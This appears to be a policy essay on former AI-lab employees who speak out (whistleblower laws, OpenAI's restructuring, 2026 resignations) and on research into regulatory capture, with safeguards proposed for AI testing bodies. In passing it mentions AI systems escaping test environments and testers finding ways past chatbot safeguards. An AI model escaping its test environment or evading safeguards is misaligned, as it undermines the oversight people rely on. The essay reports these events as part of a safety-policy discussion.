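One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 and attached the letter to his statement. Saunders (2024) said he resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that the companies would make responsible decisions on their own. He supported mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. He and Kokotajlo had also publicly backed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month.

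SB 1047 included whistleblower protections, and Senator Wiener put similar ones into SB 53 months before he added a requirement to publish a safety framework. In Washington, Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024, after anonymous staff had complained to the financial regulator. He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Hawley co-sponsored it.

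| What the signatories asked for | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts against criticism about risks | no contracts that stop covered staff from reporting to officials or managers | staff cannot sign away their right to report |
| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to directors | no such duty |
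| Freedom to raise concerns inside the company, with regulators or in public | protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company who can act | protects reports to regulators, Congress and supervisors |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | no protection | no protection |

The legislation most closely matches the signatories' letter on conduct that is legal but dangerous. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has good reason to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The federal bill covers a company's failure to respond to a similar danger. Older American law protects federal employees in nearly the same terms, so this wording did not have to come from the letter. The signatories more likely persuaded legislators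 that AI companies needed such a rule.

Neither text covers disclosures to the public. SB 53 may protect an employee who tells California's attorney general about a dangerous model, but it does not protect her if she posts the same facts online. One argument for this limit is that a published weakness can help attackers and nobody can withdraw it. But the signatories wanted employees to be able to go to the public as a last resort when officials do nothing, and few officials yet have the power to stop a release.

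SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a fault would probably not be covered. California gave the norm legal force, but for fewer people and fewer kinds of speech than the signatories had proposed.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Former staff next opposed OpenAI's plan to free its commercial arm from the control of its non-profit. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal court to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Unlike outside lawyers, they could describe how OpenAI's leaders had used the non-profit's control to recruit and reassure staff. Four of the twelve, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, had signed the 2024 letter by name.

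Later that month, more than thirty people, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025). Nisan Stiennon, an engineer who had left in 2020, said that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed" and that its duty to humanity ruled out giving up non-profit control (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*). His argument was about OpenAI's founding promises, so it hardly mattered that his knowledge of its models was five years old.

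Twelve days after news of that letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on conditions that included a non-profit safety committee with the power to halt a release. Paul Christiano joined that committee in 2026.

The former employees were at most partly responsible for OpenAI's change of course. OpenAI said it made the change after talks with the two attorneys general, who had legal authority over the charity and had taken an interest in the plan before April. Musk was also suing, and other charities had objected. Former staff probably made it harder for OpenAI to present non-profit control as a technicality, since some had joined because of that control.

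### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

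Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Forlini objected that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. Coxon did urge other researchers to "call for different conditions", but that request is too vague to write into law.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Two of Anthropic's research leaders did respond in support of the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

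Coxon brought a large audience to the idea that the industry should slow down, which was already spreading within AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed slowing down two days before Coxon's post, and the summer's escapes from test environments had already alarmed many researchers. Four days after the post, Dario Amodei also called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that began with Coxon and grew with the chief executives' statements.

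Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, and Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) asked for much more specific rules. Benton wanted companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report near-misses as well as incidents. He also wanted minimum standards for their safety frameworks, with independent assessors checking that companies meet them. SB 53 contains neither minimum standards nor independent audits, so he was asking for the parts of the norm that had not become law.

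David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

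Robinson wanted companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. The nuclear industry's safety body similarly looked to outside experience after Three Mile Island, bringing in navy veterans to teach plant managers. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures improve particular defences, but Robinson's complaint was about the pace of launches.

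### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 letter, told employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that company safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but, he wrote, lacked time "and people like you".

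Benton said his former colleagues believe that if they leave, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. A recent decision at OpenAI supports staying. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved a new version of its Astra model because it had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Someone inside the company had to run those tests and report the failure, which an outside critic could not have done.

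OpenAI's earlier history is less encouraging. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk. Safety researchers who can't get resources or publish have little influence to lose by leaving.

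Employees who stay can also speak together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. But signing beside a chief executive carries little risk, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. The statement therefore put pressure on Washington but very little on the signatories' employers.

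Coxon's case suggests that departures have the most effect when some colleagues stay. He drew attention, and Hubinger and Marks made his account of Anthropic's private fears hard to dismiss. The marketing blog ContentGrip, in *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, advises companies that a critic who leaves is a manageable risk, but colleagues who confirm the criticism can be a bigger problem. If everyone had already taken Bengio's advice, nobody inside could have confirmed Coxon's account. Bengio's advice is more convincing for people whose managers ignore their results than for those who can still stop a launch.

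### What former staff know and what holds them back

Robinson knows how much time his team had to write a safety report, which an outside critic would not learn from reading it. Former staff can also tell officials which documents to ask for. They are more believable when they have given something up to speak. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He still owned OpenAI equity, which might have given him a reason to attack only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

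Most people who leave after several years, however, own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and both companies were preparing to sell stock to the public in 2026. Even without a ban on criticism, they are not allowed to reveal trade secrets, so they often have to state a conclusion without the evidence for it. Employees who remain face the more immediate risk of losing their jobs. Bot Mutiny relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nothing suggests a link with Robinson's resignation, and the allegation may be correct, but other researchers will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

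Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself among its longest-serving employees, so someone who left in 2024 may by now know few of the people there and none of the current models. They can still give evidence about the company's promises and management, but they are a poor guide to whether its current safeguards work.

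A researcher who may need a job at one of a handful of companies also has reason to criticise them politely. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* traces where several senior people went after leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, joined the same start-up. METR offers Benton more independence, but it still needs developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models.

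The OpenAI critics of 2024 and 2025 were almost an organised group. They agreed on a text, the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them, and several of the same people appeared in the letter, the Senate hearing and the court case. The people who left in 2026 acted separately. They broadly agreed about the danger, but Coxon called for different conditions, Benton for audits, Robinson for nuclear-style engineering and Bengio for resignations. The earlier group gave legislators four clauses to work from, and versions of the first three are now in California law. It also had more than a year to press for them before SB 53 became law, while the critics of 2026 only began speaking out that September.

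## What studies of other regulators show, and the safeguards against capture

Nobody has measured whether the officials who test AI models are gentler with companies that later hire them. The testing bodies are about three years old, employ few people and keep many of their findings private. Economists have studied the question in older agencies, where thousands of officials made comparable decisions before changing jobs. Their results differ, and the reasons they differ help predict where AI testing is most at risk of capture.

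### Two ways a future job could affect an official

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that nobody has to propose a deal, because officials can see whom the industry has hired before and work out what it rewards. Ordinary anti-corruption rules do little about this because there is no agreement to uncover.

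The rival prediction is that ambitious officials will work harder and take on difficult cases to show their skill, because companies hire former officials for it. In a less flattering version, called regulatory schooling, officials also gain from making the rules complicated, because companies will then pay for someone who understands them.

An AI tester could have either motive. If she finds a new way past a chatbot's safeguards, she advertises her ability to every developer. If she then calls the flaw minor, she may please the developer that built the chatbot.

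### Patent examiners and their future employers

Patent examiners seem to favour the firms that later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners leave for such firms, which pay better. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't appear generous just because they chose strong applications from firms they like.

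Patent examiners who left for law firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. At the lower figure, they granted roughly 76 of every hundred applications instead of 67. These patents received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker ones.

Several results count against the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose work they have come to admire. The same examiners were also generous, though less so, to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might also have found work. They favoured firms near their old universities too, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The bias was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weakened in recessions, and there is no obvious reason why admiration would follow the business cycle.

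### Tougher lawyers and safer banks

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, show the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 of them and 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive.

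Lawyers who left for firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been the tougher enforcers while at the SEC. Compared with cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm with a middling amount of SEC work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28 per cent higher damages and a 7.4 per cent greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But on some measures, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni, possibly because contacts mattered more than courtroom skill in those jobs.

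deHaan and colleagues could only study cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so an official who quietly let an investigation drop would not appear in their data. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found dealings between current and former staff long before any case reached court. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

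The evidence on bank regulators is broader but less precise. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 CVs collected from a professional networking site. More regulators left for private jobs in the states and years with the most severe enforcement. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect fewer departures at such times. But Lucca and colleagues called this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". They counted moves and did not observe whether a regulator had been strict with the bank that hired her. The departures could also be explained by banks in trouble needing people who know the rules.

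Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average, and the firm relied less on borrowed money. Neither happened when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only public actions.

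So a former official can make a company safer, which is encouraging for AI, where Paul Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. But regulators can order banks to reduce their risks, and banks may hire experts because of that pressure. An AI company that submits to government tests voluntarily has less reason to give a former tester real authority.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate attitudes that people call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulty of meeting its standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two attitudes were associated with hoping for a future job in the industry, but not with past employment in it. Attitudes are weaker evidence than decisions, since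 a sympathetic inspector may still report violations. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and other SEC lawyers, in a smaller sample.

### Why the results differ

How the prospect of a future job affects a regulator's strictness depends partly on what the employer sells. A patent firm's clients want patents, so a strict examiner costs the firm money. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is strict, and it wants people who know how prosecutors build a case.

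Visibility also matters. An SEC lawsuit is public, and a weak one may embarrass the lawyer who brought it, while a generous patent attracts little attention. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this check as mostly a "rubber stamp". The law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter. Work on new rules may also be more exposed to capture than work in court. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites research by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, who found that officials who later left for private jobs had issued fewer rules than colleagues who stayed, and that their rules were less costly to obey.

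The studies also measured different things. Suppose two officials are scored out of ten on how strictly they treat each of five companies. One scores 8 for four companies and 5 for her likely future employer, an average of 7.4. The other scores 7 for all five. A researcher who compares averages will conclude that the first official is stricter, while one who looks at each company separately will find that she favours her likely future employer. The SEC and banking studies are closer to the first method and the patent study uses the second, so both sets of results could be right.

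Elisabeth Kempf studied 245 credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's. In Emery and Faccio's summary, investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was also more likely to get a job there.

AI testing shares two features with patent examination that encourage leniency. Testers may later work for the company they are testing, and outsiders seldom see the full results. But AI companies also want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, just as law firms that defend clients against the SEC want to hire good prosecutors. Testers therefore have good reason to find flaws, and leniency is more of a risk in later judgements, such as how serious a flaw is or whether it justifies a delay.

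There won't soon be enough data to show whether staff at AI testing bodies favor the companies that later hire them. A simple comparison would need about 440 decisions on future employers and 440 on other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the patent examiners'. No AI testing body makes nearly that many. Testing bodies could start assigning staff to models at random where their skills allow, and recording each person's view of a flaw before the team agrees on one, so that someone could examine the records in ten years.

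### What AI policy experts worry about

Most evidence so far on capture in AI policy comes from people who follow that policy closely. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups, a foundation and Congress. Four were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

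| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: companies choose which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: companies fund or promote particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management: companies decide what officials learn | 9 |

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern. Some gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting, because such announcements could define what regulation would look like. California later wrote company safety frameworks into law. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of influence isn't always harmful.

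The experts disagreed about job moves. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as the first rules existed, because the people who wrote them would be in demand. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic and Dean Ball's to OpenAI fit that forecast. Nobody suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought financial regulators had with banks. However, the interviews took place before the US AI Safety Institute named most of its leaders.

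Interviews like these record experts' concerns, but they can't show that a company changed a rule. Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time. Their answers still help in choosing safeguards, because ethics rules for people who change jobs don't address the two channels the experts named most often.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Public comments let outsiders see some of the information that companies give regulators. American agencies invite comments on proposed rules and must consider them. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of that idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 2,664 substantial comments about AI sent to ten federal agencies in response to 40 proposals and requests for information. They used language models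 to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they had labelled by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Over half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was still awaiting peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

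Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the fear of capture through information. Their count can't show which comments persuaded an official. A company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite sources in its comments, and its most important evidence may be unpublished internal data. Trade associations also speak for companies, so industry as a whole cited more than the figure for businesses suggests.

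Companies can also benefit from the content of safety arguments. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI firms. By contrast, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that binding rules written for a particular technology will favour the large companies that help to shape them. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm.

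A company might use the same warning about dangerous models to argue for a standard it can ignore or for a licence its smaller rivals can't afford. Both dangers are plausible, and they call for opposite remedies. Legislators therefore need to know what a proposed rule would require and whether anyone outside the industry can check the claim behind it. They learn little from the fact that a safety argument suits a company.

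### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period may bar a former official from contacting her old office or from taking the new job at all. A ban on contact limits how a company can use her friendships, but only a ban on the job weakens her motive to please the company while she is still in office.

Some evidence suggests that bans on officials taking industry jobs work. Tenekedjieva, whose study Emery and Faccio describe, found that American insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been lenient in their financial oversight, and that laws restricting such moves led to stricter oversight. Emery and Faccio themselves studied more than 420,000 people in senior corporate posts. They found that firms won more government contracts after appointing officials who had left an agency within the past two years, but not after appointing people who had left earlier.

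That seems to offer only weak support for a two-year limit. The median gap between the two jobs in the second group was 14 years, so the comparison can't show whether two years is better than one or three.

Contact bans are easier to get around. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before the agency for a year after leaving, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise his new law firm behind the scenes. Acoba's conditions on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic left a similar gap.

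A strict ban on taking company jobs could make it much harder for an AI testing body to hire. Suppose a tester earns £145,000 a year and a company would pay her £1 million. If she had to spend two years in a university job at her old salary before joining the company, she would give up about £1.7 million, and her knowledge of current models would go out of date. Many good candidates would refuse the government post. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to argue for such bans, partly because the hope of a better job may make patent examiners work harder.

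Sheila Bair, former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators joining institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, object to treating all job moves as one practice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes research on 495 people who moved from government to large American companies, of whom only 128 stayed in the sector where they had worked before. A ban within one sector would leave most such people plenty of choice, but an AI tester would have very little, because few employers outside the leading developers need her skills.

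### Recusal and the sale of shares

Recusal keeps an official away from decisions about a former or prospective employer. With only three or four leading developers, it would often make a tester much less useful to an agency. Collin Burns would have had this problem at CAISI. The patent study also suggests that recusal prevents only some of the favouritism, since examiners were generous to nearby firms that never hired them.

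Selling shares removes the most direct conflict of interest, but none of these studies tested the effect of a forced sale. The agency keeps the expertise of anyone who joins, but some people will not join if they must give up shares in a fast-growing private company. An agency can reduce this deterrent by letting them sell at a fair price, as Ian Hogarth did. A promise of future shares is harder to deal with, and a tester who holds one should not work on that company's models until she has given it up.

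### Published contacts

Former SEC staff must file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. According to *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group POGO, more than 400 of them filed almost 2,000 notices between 2001 and 2010. The notices let POGO count contacts that would otherwise have been invisible, but they don't show that disclosure made anyone behave better. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough.

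Publishing records of calls drives away few recruits, but it might make engineers more guarded when they talk. An AI agency could therefore publish the date, participants and general subject of each call but keep security details private. The rule should cover current testers who call former colleagues as well as former officials who call the agency.

### Pay, in-house tests and mixed panels

Higher pay makes a company's offer less tempting, so people stay longer. Agencies have found it increasingly hard to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Even a moderate pay rise might persuade an AI tester to stay for a fourth year, when she is most useful.

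Experienced staff also let an agency run its own tests instead of relying on a company's account. Wei and colleagues regard technical capacity in government as an urgent need. Building it costs money but does not deprive the agency of expertise. But technical capacity does not guarantee neutrality. One interviewee thought that extra technical staff in Congress made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because these staff prevent mistakes or because they share the industry's outlook.

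A panel with members from companies, universities and civil society guards better against agenda-setting, because any member can ask why a risk is missing from the list. The public comments suggest that university members would also bring more published research. But panels take time, and an agency that left out company engineers would lose people who know what is practical. The interests of the engineers' employers matter more than how many of them serve on a panel, as the ozone panels' trouble with methyl bromide producers showed.

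### A tester who returns to her old company

The table shows what each safeguard would do if a researcher left an AI company, tested its models for the government for two years and then went back.

| Safeguard | Effect on her | What it would miss | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | she gains nothing if the model passes | loyalty, and hopes of returning | low, unless it deters her from joining |
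| Recusal | she tests only other companies' models | favours to other possible employers | high, since she knows this company best |
| Published contacts | outsiders can see how often she talks to old colleagues | what they say | low |
| Better pay and in-house tests | she may stay longer, and colleagues can repeat her work | assumptions that the whole team shares | none, but expensive |
| Mixed panel | others review how serious she thinks a flaw is | flaws she never reports | some delay |
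| Ban on contact after leaving | she can't lobby her former office | private advice to the company | low |
| Ban on returning for two years | a favour brings no quick reward | a reward after the ban ends | high |

Paul Christiano's career comes closest to this. A cooling-off period would not have affected his move to the OpenAI Foundation's board, because it starts when an official leaves and he remained an adviser to CAISI. Recusal did apply, and CAISI lost his help with testing as a result.

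A sensible agency would require the hypothetical researcher to sell her shares, and would insist on a public record of her contacts. It could keep her off her old company's models for the first year, then let her help test them if someone else decides how serious the results are. It would also require her to report job talks with any company at once and stop working on that company's models. A short ban on contact after she leaves would be a small burden. A two-year ban on returning is harder to justify for an ordinary tester than for the director, who can delay a report or soften its conclusions.

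These rules would not change how she thinks. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw no targeted remedy for cultural capture. The agency can at least look for its effects by asking a second tester, who has never worked for the company, to rate the same flaws without seeing her ratings. If her ratings are regularly milder than the second tester's, the agency will have evidence of a bias she may not know she has.
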